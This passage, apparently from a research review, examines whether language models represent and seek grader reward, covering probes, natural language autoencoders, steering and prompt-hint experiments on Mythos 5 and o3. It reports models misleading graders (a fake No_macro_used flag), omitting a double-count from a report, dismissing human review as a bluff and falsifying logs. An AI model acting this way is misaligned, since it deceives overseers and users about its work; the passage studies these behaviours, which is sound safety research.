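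*Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* supports the view that the signal comes first. Researchers trained models to navigate mazes marked with emotionally neutral symbols, some rewarded and some punished. The directions they extracted from the activations for rewarded and punished paths were nearly opposite. Steering with the punishment direction made models backtrack excessively, refuse requests and express uncertainty on tasks unrelated to the maze, even when the models had never seen the maze. These effects largely persisted when supervised finetuning replaced reinforcement learning, so they don't depend on training with a reward.

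Work on capabilities supports the same conclusion. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize* (2026) found that reinforcement learning added few new features and continually changed the relative importance of existing ones. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recovered about 80 percent of the performance gain by steering the original model with the features that training had changed.

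A value signal in a model trained on visible scores is weak evidence that the visible scores created it, unless the signal is weaker in a matched model trained with hidden scores.

### When score and correctness agree

In all of Xu and colleagues' results, a representation of expected score would look the same as a representation of expected correctness, because the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Telling the two apart requires a grader that makes mistakes.

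Suppose a grader marks 1,000 attempts at the median function with these results:

| | Grader passes it | Grader fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct function | 500 | 40 |
| Incorrect function | 60 | 400 |

The grader's score matches correctness on 900 of the 1,000 answers. A probe that detects correctness perfectly, but contains no information about the grader, therefore predicts the score correctly 90 percent of the time. All 100 of its errors are on the answers where the score and correctness differ.

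Real probes are noisy, which makes the overall figure even less useful. A probe that reads correctness with 85 percent accuracy would predict the score on 765 of the 900 agreements and 15 of the 100 disagreements, or 780 in total. A probe that reads the score itself with 78 percent accuracy would also get 780 right, but 78 of those would be disagreements. Reporting only the overall accuracy of 78 percent would hide this difference.

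A probe trained on all 1,000 answers can do well by learning correctness. If the researcher takes equal numbers from the four cells, correctness predicts the score only half the time, but the smallest cell limits the set to 160 answers, which is very few for a hidden state with thousands of coordinates. Collecting 1,000 correct answers that this grader fails would take about 25,000 attempts, so it is easier to build a grader with known flaws.

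A probe could also succeed on the disagreements by detecting hardcoding, if most of the incorrect functions that pass contain hardcoded test results. The researcher can avoid this by changing the grader and keeping the answers the same. Every prompt says that the user wants the average of the two middle values. Half the prompts say that the tests require this, and half say that the tests require the lower middle value. The researcher pairs each kind of prompt with both a function that returns the average and one that returns the lower value. Neither the function nor the stated test rule alone then predicts the score better than chance, while the user's satisfaction depends only on the function. If a linear probe predicts the score here and on tasks with other conventions, it must be reading something the model computed by combining the rule with the answer. The probe should be linear because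 a two-layer probe could combine them itself.

### Other look-alikes

Correctness isn't the only thing that can pass for expected score.

| Look-alike | Why it predicts the score | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Question difficulty | Models score better on easy questions. | Compare different answers to the same question, after the model has begun writing. |
| Confidence | Models are often surer of answers that turn out to be right. | Include answers that the model is sure are right but has good reason to think the grader will reject. |
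| Text quality | Graders often prefer fluent, polite or detailed answers. | Keep the text fixed and change the grader. Run the same probe on a model that never trained with that grader. |
| Being tested | Tests usually come with scores and clear criteria. | Announce a test in every prompt and vary only how well the answer will score. |
| Position in the text | Success often becomes clear late in an answer. | Compare tokens at matched positions. |

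In an early study of preference training, *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Luke Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) trained some small models to prefer helpful and harmless answers and others to prefer toxic ones. Their probes distinguished rewarded from penalized text with at least 99.8 percent accuracy. But another model had rewritten the texts to be more or less harmful, and the probes were equally accurate whether training had favored harmless or toxic answers. A probe could get this result by detecting toxicity, without any information about what had been rewarded. In a separate sentiment task, where the probes had to predict a graded reward for each word, the correlation with the true reward was between 0.02 and 0.09.

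In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on reward models to classify answers by qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. On the easier version of their benchmark, probes on two reward models built on Llama 3.1 averaged 77.9 and 79.6 percent. Probes on the ordinary Llama 3.1 chat model, which had not been trained to score anything, averaged 75.2 percent. Most of what the probes could read was therefore available without reward-model training.

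*The Value Axis* used 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule and sees +1 or −1 after each attempt. For the first paragraph written after the player had worked out the rule, the researchers averaged Qwen3-8B's activations before and after the point where the text satisfied the rule, then subtracted the "before" average from the "after" average. The resulting direction separated the two parts of the paragraph with an AUC above 0.95 on rules that weren't used to build it. But the "after" tokens always come later in the paragraph, so a direction that represents position could also do well on this test. Position can't easily explain why activations along the same direction were higher when the model said its answer to a mathematics problem was correct, or why this pattern reversed when the researchers asked whether the answer was incorrect.

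*The Value Axis* also examines a model that others had trained to treat any mention of a fictional company, Wood Labs, as a sign of evaluation, and to add type hints to its Python code during evaluations. After this training, the model's value signal was about 0.7 standard deviations higher on Wood Labs prompts than on deployment prompts. The paper gives two possible reasons. The model may associate evaluation with reward, or a task with a clear criterion may look easier to complete. Probes for awareness of a grader target the evaluation cue itself.

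### From information to use

Even a probe that passes all of these controls shows only that information about the expected score is present. *The Value Axis* provides some of the better evidence that a model uses such information. Steering Qwen3-8B towards high value made it backtrack less on mathematics problems and write code with fewer comments, while steering it towards low value made it backtrack more and explain itself at length. The model seems to use something like an estimate of success to decide whether to continue with its current approach.

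A model can use the estimate this way without having a high score as its goal. A model whose only goal was to write a correct median function would also benefit from estimating how likely its draft was to fail.

Two further results suggest that this direction doesn't measure what the model wants. The researchers trained 50 copies of the model to pick a particular word from a list. That word then had the highest value of all the options in 36.2 percent of trials, up from 21 percent, so another word still ranked higher in most trials. And when they steered the value of an option in the user's prompt, the model didn't choose that option more often. They conclude that the direction reflects the model's confidence in its own course rather than the appeal of an option.

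Testing whether expected score is a goal would require changing the score the model expects from an option without changing the option itself. For example, the model could choose between two median functions, one that the user wants and one that the tests accept. If steering the representation to raise either function's expected score made the model choose that function, even against the user's request, the representation would be driving the choice as a goal would. The researcher would first have to show that the representation follows the grader even when the grader is wrong. Otherwise, steering might only have changed which function the model believed was correct.

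## Testing whether awareness of a grader drives behavior

Probes for expected score look for a model's estimate of how well its answer will do. A model might represent something simpler, such as the fact that a grader will read its work, and let that shape what it writes. Anthropic reported a study of this in June 2026 in the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are one network with different safeguards. (A system card describes the safety and capability tests run on a new model.) During training, Anthropic's researchers had noticed that the model sometimes appeared to know how its work would be graded. They measured how often this happened in coding environments, then suppressed this apparent awareness to see what changed.

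This model came out of a company's regular training, unlike the Haiku model trained on invented documents. The researchers worked with a different version of Mythos 5 from the one released, and Anthropic warns that the differences could lead to significantly different results.

### Turning activations into text

The main instrument was a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built from two language models. The first, the verbalizer, receives a single activation vector from the model under study and writes a short description of it. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to produce the original vector. If $h$ is the activation, $z$ the description and $R(z)$ the reconstruction, training minimizes

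$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

Both models start as copies of the model under study. They first train on summaries of ordinary text. At that point, the reconstructions account for about 30 to 40 percent of the variance in the activations. Further training raises this to between 60 and 80 percent.

The formula doesn't require descriptions to be true. The two models could in principle develop a private code, but the reconstructions got only slightly worse when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts or translated them into French. A bigger problem is that the verbalizer sometimes invents details. Given a passage about Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. It was right more often about general themes than about details, and its claims were more likely to be true when they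 recurred at neighboring tokens. These claims were about the text, so researchers could check them against it, but they have no similar record for checking whether a model was representing its grader.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested the method indirectly, on a model's suspicion that it is being tested. The NLA reported this suspicion more often on evaluations than in real use, and less often when the researchers rewrote the prompts to be more realistic. It flagged two of 50 real sessions with Anthropic's coding tool, and both were about designing evaluations.

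### How often the model represented a grader

For the Mythos 5 study, Anthropic's researchers took 50 random tokens from the model's own text in each training episode, ran the NLA on the activations at those tokens, and had the descriptions judged for any reference to a grader. A Claude model then read a summary of the environment, the transcript, any flagged descriptions and the text around them, and decided whether the episode showed grader awareness that the model being trained had not put into words.

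The second pass matters because rare errors add up over 50 tokens. If the first judge wrongly flagged one description in 100, and its errors were independent, about 40 percent of episodes with no grader awareness would still get at least one flag. But if the summary used in the second pass said how the environment was graded, the judge may have been more likely to find awareness where a model did the grading.

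The second judge also sorted the awareness into two kinds. In nominal awareness, the model only represents that a grader exists, for example that something will check the median function it is writing. In exploitative awareness, the model considers how the grader will interpret an action. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues retell a case that fits the second kind, from Anthropic's description of grader awareness in an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. The task forbade macros in a script, but the model used one anyway and defined a variable called No_macro_used, set to True, at the top. The NLA's descriptions mentioned a presumed grader and described the variable as a way to mislead it. The model's visible text mentioned neither a grader nor an attempt to mislead one.

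Anthropic had separately divided its coding environments by their risk of "grader hacking", which means exploiting graders that are language models. Nominal and exploitative awareness were both considerably more common in the high-risk environments, and exploitative awareness was almost absent elsewhere. Most of the awareness in the high-risk environments was still nominal.

This is roughly what we would expect if the model had learned when attending to the grader raises its score, since a well-worded note can raise the score from a language model grader but can't make a failing unit test pass. But the two groups of environments also differ in their prompts and objectives, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of grader type.

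### Checking the readings with probes

Because NLAs invent things, the researchers wanted a measurement that didn't depend on generated text. They recorded the model's activations at the end of the prompt "The Assistant is writing code:" and at the end of five longer versions. These added that the assistant was in a training episode, that it would be graded on correctness, that it would be graded on style, that a language model would judge the style, or that the assistant was using a style that exploits such a judge. The difference between a longer version and the short one gives a direction $v$. The score for a token with activation $h$ is

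$$\cos(h - \bar h,\; v)$$

where $\bar h$ is the mean of all the activations collected. A score near 1 means that the token's activation departs from the average in the same direction as the prompt about grading.

The high-risk environments aligned more strongly with these directions than the low-risk ones when scored on the same 50 tokens per episode. Within the high-risk group, episodes that the NLA procedure had marked as grader-aware aligned more strongly than the rest. The second comparison is more useful because it holds the type of environment fixed.

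This agreement still provides only limited support. A direction built from one pair of sentences captures every difference between them, including the subject of style, so an episode might score high simply because it contains a lot of discussion of style. Elsewhere in the same card, Anthropic compared NLAs and similar probes as measures of evaluation awareness and found only a weak correlation between them. Both distinguished test scenarios from real use overall, but on many individual scenarios only the NLAs showed a clear separation, while the probes did better on only a few.

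A third method, searching for grader awareness with sparse autoencoders, did not find it. The researchers suggest that the dictionary had no suitable feature or that their way of interpreting features missed it, and that either could happen because grader awareness is made up of several other concepts. Features for reward-model biases had been easy to find with a sparse autoencoder in Haiku, but that model had been trained on half a million documents about those biases. A search for a single "grader" feature can therefore fail even when the model's activations represent the information in some other form.

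### Awareness over the course of training

The researchers also applied the NLA procedure to snapshots of the model from different points in training. As a third measure, they used a monitor that checked only the model's written reasoning for references to guidelines or instructions that the task didn't contain. In the high-risk environments, all three measures rose during training. Nominal awareness rose more than exploitative awareness, and the monitor flagged far fewer episodes than the NLA did.

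Anthropic concludes that its training gives the model an incentive to be aware of the grader. Another possible explanation is that a more capable model gets better at recognizing its situation, regardless of what training rewards. In that case, grader awareness would have risen in every coding environment, whereas it rose mainly in the high-risk ones. But the researchers had no matched model trained without model-based graders, so they can't tell how much of the rise came from rewarding attention to the grader.

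### Suppressing the awareness

To find out whether the representation affects behavior, the researchers steered against it. They built three vectors by comparing the plain coding prompt with prompts in which the assistant:

- is in a training environment and will be graded
- is exploiting its language-model judge
- is using a style that explicitly exploits such a judge

As a control, they built a fourth vector from two sentences about a train, one saying it arrives at the station and one saying it leaves. They applied the vectors at every layer on a random sample of the high-risk environments, weakly enough that output quality hardly fell.

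They then counted three habits in the model's messages to the user: flagging minor decisions as judgment calls, advertising its own good conduct, and declaring that it was following the user's instructions. For the median function, a message with all three might say that averaging the two middle values was a judgment call, that the model had been careful to leave the tests alone, and that it had done exactly what the user asked.

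Steering against grader awareness made these habits rarer. It also lowered the part of the reward that depends on behavior, and the most narrowly targeted vector lowered it most. So the model was writing some of these sentences partly because it represented a grader, and writing them raised its reward. The researchers didn't measure other effects systematically, but they report that steering mainly changed the presentation and left the content of the solutions and the approach to the code largely unchanged.

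My first reservation about reading this as reward-seeking is that steering a model away from "a style that exploits a judge" may reduce stylistic flourishes directly, whether or not the model represents a judge. Comparing against a vector built from sentences about elaborate and plain coding styles, with no mention of a grader, could rule this out, but the pair of sentences about trains can't. The objection applies less to the vector whose sentences mention grading but not style.

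The second is that a representation of a grader can trigger a habit without the model seeking reward. If training repeatedly rewarded "this was a judgment call" in episodes where the model represented a grader, that representation could have become a cue for the phrase. Removing the representation would then remove the phrase, even if the model had never learned what graders reward. Distinguishing such a habit from reward-seeking requires changing the model's representation of what its grader rewards, which Anthropic didn't do.

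Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did vary it, in a toy setting. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number while the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, contained a line of code that rewards even ones. The model always gave an odd number without that line, but with it almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. They took the NLA's description of the activation at the end of the line, changed "reward" to "penalty" throughout, and passed both versions to the reconstructor. They used the difference between the two reconstructions as a steering vector, which they added only at that token.

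The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and more often than with a random vector. The edit didn't alter the words "odd" and "even", so it can't simply have made odd numbers more likely. It apparently changed what the model took the reward to be, and the model chose accordingly. The result is narrow, because the model's behavior on this prompt is brittle and the model may read a reward function placed among a developer's instructions as an instruction. It is still more relevant to the question about visible scores than the Mythos 5 result, because the edit changed the content of the model's belief without changing the request.

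### Training prompts that look like real use

If the habits depend on representing a grader, they should weaken when the model has no reason to expect one. The researchers ran the same NLA procedure on coding transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of the model and found little grader awareness. Something in the training environments must therefore have been prompting that awareness.

They next made the training prompts look more like real use by rewriting the user's message and swapping in parts of the software that surrounds the model in deployment. The three habits became rarer and the reward fell, as they had under steering. But NLA-measured awareness fell only modestly, which is hard to reconcile with any simple account.

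An invented example shows why. Suppose half of all episodes are grader-aware, and the model flags judgment calls in 60 percent of those and 20 percent of the rest, for an overall rate of 40 percent. If the edits reduce awareness from 50 to 40 percent of episodes and change nothing else, the overall rate falls only to 36 percent. If it falls to 25 percent instead, awareness accounts for 4 of the 15 points and some other feature of the prompts for the remaining 11. But awareness could have weakened within episodes that still counted as aware, which a yes-or-no measure would miss. Anthropic also concludes that grader awareness is one of several influences on these habits.

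The card distinguishes two ways grader awareness could cause problems. The model might behave as the developers wanted only when it expects a grader, so its training would not carry over to real use. Or rewarding the model for inferring how it will be graded might teach it to exploit success criteria in general.

The study gives some evidence of a mild form of the first problem. The habits that depend on the grader are superficial, and Anthropic doubts that all of them are desirable, so a user might be glad to lose them. The researchers saw no egregious increase in bad behavior when they steered the model against awareness of a grader. Such an increase would have suggested a more worrying possibility, that the model's good conduct also depended on expecting a grader. But they counted only the three habits, so they could have missed a small increase.

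The study has no direct evidence either way on the second problem. Anthropic argues that a general tendency to exploit criteria would probably have shown up in its other alignment tests, but concedes that those tests may not resemble real use and that the model can often recognize them as tests. The card describes the experiment that would address the question, steering the model towards grader awareness and looking for more exploitative behavior, but the researchers didn't run it.

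### Steering towards a grader

The closest work to this missing experiment is *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment*, an early research update on Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open model. The researchers wrote 270 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a script would verify the answer or a human would evaluate it. They averaged the differences in activations between the two versions, then added or subtracted the result at every token.

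Steering towards the script made the model more willing to cause a death and to leak documents in fictional company scenarios. In text adventures, it killed and sought power more often but deceived and manipulated less. On trivia questions, it gave more answers it knew were false, sometimes after reasoning that the expected answer on a trivia test is often a common misconception. Other results don't fit this pattern. In chess against an unbeatable program, the model thought more about cheating but didn't cheat more. On ImpossibleBench, another test of reward hacking, steering towards the human increased hacking instead.

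Its researchers think the vector shifts the model towards a different persona, because believing that grading is automated is no obvious reason to let someone die. This isn't quite the experiment Anthropic described, since both versions of every prompt include a grader. A commenter on the post found that the vector had a cosine similarity of 0.76 with a direction for checking correctness rather than overall quality, 0.66 with one for a machine rather than a human evaluator, and 0.00 with one for merely mentioning grading. So the vector doesn't seem to change the model's awareness that grading is happening.

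The commenter also steered with the two main components separately and with a random vector of the same size. In each cell below, the first figure comes from steering in the negative direction (towards the human, for the original vector) and the second comes from steering in the positive direction. The last column appears to measure how much the model favors a stated grading rule over the general quality of its answer.

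| Vector | Causes a death | Leaks documents | Reward-hacking gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14% / 84% | 34% / 92% | 5 / 32 |
| Machine or human evaluator only | 32% / 74% | 82% / 90% | 8 / 30 |
| Correctness or quality only | 22% / 92% | 38% / 92% | 11 / 16 |
| Random | 54% / 36% | 94% / 48% | 17 / 14 |

The random vector moved the leaking rate by 46 points, so the original vector's 58-point effect on leaking is hard to interpret. The reward-hacking gap is easier to interpret because it barely changed with the random vector but changed substantially with the identity of the evaluator. In this model, representing the evaluator as a machine seems to give the stated rule more weight and quality less. A firm conclusion would require testing more random vectors and larger models.

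### Stronger readings and later models

Some accounts of the Mythos 5 findings claim more than the system card does. One Hacker News commenter wrote that the model sometimes presents reward hacking as "good engineering practice" to avoid detection. The phrase comes from one transcript, in which a coding agent found the reference solution in the project's history and used it. The task didn't forbid this, but the agent didn't mention it in its final report. The NLA output described reasoning that had to look like good engineering practice and not just like matching the grader. The commenter added the motive of avoiding detection and generalized from one transcript to a habit.

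Anthropic has also been less careful in places. The Mythos 5 card warns that an NLA description, taken alone, indicates that the model associates its situation with a concept, but doesn't establish that the model is reasoning about that concept or acting on it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published a month later, describes a case from internal use in which the model fetched a web page with a forbidden tool. The main text says that NLA readings "suggest" the model was speculating about a grader, while the figure caption says that they "show" it.

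The Opus 5 card adds cases but doesn't repeat the steering experiment. It applies NLAs to transcripts that other monitors had flagged as concerning, mostly from an early snapshot. The first pattern it lists is the model representing its task as having a grader or hidden test to satisfy. In one example, the model was auditing expenses and noticed that two rules would count the same receipt twice. Its visible reasoning said it would include both charges and note the overlap. At the same tokens, the NLA produced "maybe the grader is lenient", and the final report gave the double-counted total without the note. Because these transcripts were selected for bad behavior, they can't show how common such representations are or whether the representations made the behavior worse.

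Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 measured awareness that the model puts into words. A Claude model read training transcripts and marked those in which the model being trained reasoned about a grader or reward that the prompt hadn't mentioned. Early in reinforcement learning, most of the longer agentic coding episodes already showed such reasoning, and the rate stayed roughly constant afterward. Opus 5 had a similar rate on matched tasks from 16 environments chosen for high awareness. In environments that train alignment and general helpfulness, the rate for Mythos 5.1 was around 5 percent at the end of training.

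The flat rate is compatible with the rise in Mythos 5 because the models and the measures both differ. But it complicates the idea that each round of reinforcement learning builds grader awareness from nothing. Mythos 5.1 may have acquired the tendency before reinforcement learning or very early in it, perhaps from its training text, which included material generated by other models.

The Opus 5 card also contains evidence that a model can represent a grader, know how to get a higher score from it, and choose not to. Anthropic screened 850 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming, and 18 received an elevated score for suspicious or strange behavior. In 16 of these, the model had found a way to get more points from the grader but decided against it, reasoning that this would be gaming the test, a hack, or meaningless given the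 purpose of the task. The screen wasn't designed to find cases where the model took the points, so these results don't show how often it declines them.

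## Putting the scoring rule in the prompt

Probing and steering require access to a model's activations, but a simpler test requires only a prompt. The experimenter gives an instruction, adds a hint that the grader rewards something else, and counts how often the model follows the hint. For the median function, the user could ask for the average of the two middle values, while a line of metadata states that the tests accept only the lower value.

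### Odd or even

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reduces this test to choosing a single number. The researchers had noticed that OpenAI's o3 wrote more about being evaluated as its training went on, and at first they thought it was reasoning about whether a scenario was real. But o3 often correctly identified a test of alignment, reasoned about it at length, and then chose the misaligned action. Its reasoning seemed to be more about how the task was graded, so the researchers wanted a task with no scenario that could be real or fake.

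The user asks for an even number, but a hint in the prompt indicates that an odd number earns the reward. The gaming rate is the share of answers that are odd. Any model can name an odd or an even number, so differences in this rate can't come from differences in ability.

The researchers compared the o3 that OpenAI released with an early and a late checkpoint from the part of its reinforcement learning that aimed only at capabilities. The late checkpoint had the highest gaming rate and the released model had the lowest. Rewording the instructions changed the rates a lot, but the late checkpoint still gamed more than the other two.

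They then renamed the reward field. The late checkpoint still followed the hint when the field was called "score" or "grade", but not when it was called "cost" or "loss", so it wasn't simply doing whatever the hint pointed to. This doesn't show that it was trying to minimize cost, because an even number both satisfies the user and avoids the cost. Attaching the cost to even numbers would distinguish between these explanations. The model also ignored the hint when the field was called "evaluation", which is unexpected if it was seeking a good evaluation.

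Another version hid the hint in Brainfuck, a programming language that is notoriously hard to read. The program prints "reward = value % 2", which equals 1 for odd numbers and 0 for even ones. The late checkpoint decoded it by reasoning alone and then gave an odd number, so it can follow the hint even when the hint is hard to read. But a puzzle in a prompt looks as if someone wants it solved, and the model may have taken the solution to be the real request.

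To rule out a misunderstanding like this, the researchers told the model that exploiting the hint would be misaligned, and then told it more and more emphatically that they didn't want it to. The late checkpoint still exploited the hint some of the time. Warning it that a given percentage of answers would be checked had only some effect, and it sometimes gave an odd number even when a check was almost certain. The gaming also continued when the prompt included a notice that a human would read the reasoning behind any answer that broke the instructions. In some of these cases, the model concluded that the notice was a bluff and that "there is no actual human review".

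The bluff shows why these results are hard to interpret. The researchers point out that they can't tell a model that odd numbers lead to shutdown and assume it will act as if this were true. They think the test measures which interpretation of the prompt a model favors, and how that changes during training. Comparing the checkpoints is more informative than any single rate because both are given the same confusing prompt.

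### Metagaming

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) use "metagaming" for reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. Wondering whether a threatened review is a bluff is an example. In tabletop games, the word describes players who choose a move using knowledge that their characters don't have.

Metagaming is broader than awareness of being tested. A model that obeys a user because a monitor might catch it disobeying is metagaming, even if it has no view on whether it is being tested. A model can also be metagaming when it is wrong about what the grader rewards. But the definition excludes cases where the task openly provides all the available information about the grading, so merely following the hint in the odd-number test wouldn't count.

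Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied part of o3's capabilities training, before any safety training. During this period, explicit remarks about being evaluated rose tenfold, as described earlier, but only on alignment tests. Metagaming, as judged by a language model that read o3's reasoning, rose on both alignment and capability tests.

In a test called Log Falsification, which tempts the model to falsify records that exceed a limit, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning hardly changed, so the rise wasn't just a result of the model writing more. Successful cheating is also an unlikely cause, because Schoen and Nitishinskaya observed very little of it in the training environments over this period. Thinking about the grader may have helped the model do honest work, or at least accompanied honest work often enough for the training updates to reinforce such thinking.

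The increase also depended on the incentives in the task. A transcript published by OpenAI shows a test in which the model answers physics questions after reading that if it scores above 50 percent, the developers will remove its knowledge of physics and not deploy it. In this test, the model reasoned more about being evaluated as training went on. It didn't do so in a version where a score below the threshold blocked deployment. If training had just given the model a habit of mentioning evaluation in every task, the increase should have appeared in both versions.

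More metagaming didn't reliably come with worse behavior. In another test, the model fills in a private survey about its desire for power and then has to give a copy to a safety board. Over training, its reasoning covered more and more ideas about what the environment might reward, but its rate of misaligned actions was about the same at the end as at the start.

Safety training had very different effects from one test to another. The table compares the late checkpoint with the deployed o3.

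| Test | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, deployed o3 | Misaligned actions, late checkpoint | Misaligned actions, deployed o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% | not given | not given |
| Physics questions | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| Log Falsification | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |

The Log Falsification result looks like a success, but the model may have learned to leave its thoughts about the grader out of its written reasoning. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether this happened. (Anthropic's work on Mythos 5 found such unspoken awareness in a different model.)

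Metagaming is much rarer in ordinary use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed it in about 0.01 percent of conversations in a sample from OpenAI's internal use of Codex, its coding agent, and in about 0.03 percent of the assistant's turns in a sample from ChatGPT. These figures come from different models and are measured in different units, so they can't be compared with each other. But they do suggest that the rates in the table depend heavily on the tests as well as on the model.

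### How often o3 acted for the grader

Højmark and colleagues measured reasoning and behavior on a wider set of tasks designed to bring out reward-seeking. These include a version of the odd-number test, coding tasks with a hidden grading script, and folders of documents in which users, graders and company leaders want different things. They used a language model to label transcripts from an early and a late o3 checkpoint. It labeled 30 to 32 percent of them as containing explicit reasoning about satisfying a grader, and 39 to 42 percent as having final actions aimed mainly at the grader.

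So in at least 7 percent of transcripts, the judge labeled the model as having acted for the grader without saying so. A count based only on written reasoning would miss these cases. But the judge had to infer the motive from the action, and Højmark and colleagues describe its labels as noisy.

Neither rate rose clearly between the two checkpoints, which fits poorly with the odd-number results. Of five kinds of test with a stated or hidden grader preference, the early checkpoint sided with the grader more on two, the late checkpoint sided with it more on two, and they tied on one. The late checkpoint searched for grading scripts and similar files more often. When the models could run commands, they searched in roughly a quarter to a third of samples. But a programmer who reads the tests before writing the median function isn't necessarily planning to cheat, and Højmark and colleagues don't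 treat the searches as proof of bad intent.

### What a sentence about reward can mean

Written reasoning seems to offer a shortcut to the motive. If a model writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" and then does X, it looks like a reward-seeker. But Turner gives at least four readings of the sentence:

- Loose talk: "reward" is shorthand for doing the task well.
- Imitation: the model has read that AIs reason about reward, and it writes the way such an AI would.
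- A means to another end: the model is an instrumental reward-seeker.
- A final goal: the model is a terminal reward-seeker.

A transcript that Schoen and Nitishinskaya published from the survey test shows how hard it is to choose between them. The late checkpoint wrote that it had to decide what to tell the safety board in order "to maximize final reward", and later added, "But we only care about grade for this conversation." Taken literally, this describes a final goal that ends with the episode. But the model uses "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably, so it may be using them loosely. A model imitating a fictional AI might also write the same words.

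During training, the model also increasingly used "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever was overseeing or scoring it, and "Redwood", as in Redwood Research, for almost anything to do with safety or evaluation. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found these uses only by reading many transcripts, so a search for the word "reward" would have missed much of the relevant reasoning.

Experimenters can check whether such a sentence has any effect by deleting it and letting the model continue from there. Earlier work on the released o3 found that its remarks about being tested influenced how often it misbehaved. But this check can't identify the model's motive, because the sentence could affect its actions even if it were only shorthand for doing well or part of a role the model was playing.

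Readers of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* disagreed about whether the odd-number test could separate the last two readings. One commenter thought it works a little like the honest tests that Redwood Research proposes. A model with long-term plans would be foolish to reveal itself for an odd number, so a model that takes the reward is probably seeking reward in the current episode. A researcher involved in the work replied that "we can't tell what it is". At this stage, nobody had trained the model to appear aligned, so it had little reason to think a small exploit was risky. It often argued that nobody would catch it or that the developers secretly wanted the exploit, sometimes because they were looking for a "cunning" model. A model with long-term plans could also correctly judge that no developer would retrain it heavily over a toy problem.

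The reply is convincing for this model, which questioned almost everything in the prompt and so was unlikely to trust any offer.

### When the hint looks like a trap

The hint can also reveal that the model is being tested. Suppose a prompt says that the user wants the average of the two middle values but the grader rewards the lower one. The model may infer that the prompt is a test of whether it obeys users, and so return the average. The experimenter would count this as loyalty to the user, even though the model chose the answer to score well.

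Højmark and colleagues publish examples of this. In one, a model writes that it should side with users because graders will reward that. In another, a late o3 checkpoint had read that the grader preferred double quotes in Python code and OpenAI's leadership preferred single quotes. It recognized that double quotes would score better, but wrote that "maybe we should purposely align with OpenAI leadership even if it reduces grade" and used single quotes. GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, wrote that a similar note might be a "trap to see if model chooses grading over OpenAI".

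The second example also shows how the experimenter can cause the problem. The model's stated reason was that the conversation emphasized the preferences of different authorities. Højmark and colleagues had told the model to consider those preferences explicitly, because without that instruction the models often ignored the note and just wrote the code. The instruction also made the conversation look more like a test.

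These examples come from an experiment with short Python tasks. Each prompt included a note describing a coding style that the grader preferred and an opposite style that another party preferred, with the two preferences swapped in half of the prompts. The gap is the difference, in percentage points, between how often the model used a style when the grader preferred it and how often it did when the other party preferred it. The gap is zero if the model ignores the note and 100 if it always uses the style the grader prefers.

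Some prompts also began with a string that named the task "subtle_bug". This string reliably makes models reason about what a task is testing. The table shows the gaps when the note was in the user's message.

| Model | Grader against users, no string | Grader against users, with string | Grader against leadership, no string | Grader against leadership, with string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early o3 checkpoint | 50 | 63 | 45 | 56 |
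| Late o3 checkpoint | 66 | 73 | 45 | 50 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40 | −5 | 19 | −9 |

Adding one line to the prompt moves GPT-5.5 from siding with the grader to siding slightly against it, so an experimenter who tried only one of these prompts could report either result. The note's position also matters, because the early o3 checkpoint had larger gaps than the late one against both users and leadership when the note was in the system or developer instructions instead.

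Højmark and colleagues expected reward-seeking to grow during training and think that metagaming hid the growth. For o3, the evidence for this explanation is weak. The checkpoints rarely recognized a test openly and then answered against the grader. In the table, the string that encourages metagaming made both checkpoints side with the grader more, not less. Højmark and colleagues put more weight on the long, wandering reasoning that metagaming produces, which makes it hard to trace an action to any one consideration. They also found that the late checkpoint was generally worse at following instructions, which would shrink its gaps regardless of its motives.

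They acknowledge that these prompts would give much the same results if reward-seeking hadn't grown at all. They prefer the reading that it did grow, partly because they found growth when they taught models the grader's preferences through finetuning, which leaves no conflict in the prompt for a model to recognize as a test.

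## Changing a model's beliefs about what is rewarded

If a model reads in its prompt what the grader prefers, it may suspect a trap. A capable model may also not believe an absurd claim, such as that OpenAI's leadership insists on for-loops. Højmark and colleagues therefore finetuned two copies of the same model on invented documents that gave opposite accounts of what the grader rewards. They then gave both copies the same tasks, with prompts that didn't mention anyone's preferences, and measured how differently the copies behaved.

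This method is called contrastive synthetic document finetuning. Samuel Marks and his team had used similar documents to help turn Haiku into a reward-seeker. Here the documents are used to measure how much a model already tries to satisfy its grader.

### Why one belief is not enough

The simplest design is to teach one copy of the model that the grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and the other that it prefers for-loops. Højmark and colleagues first tried this kind of design on models they had trained to please a known party, teaching them one party's preference at a time. The models' code shifted by about the same amount whichever party the documents described, so they couldn't use the test to tell whom a model was trying to please.

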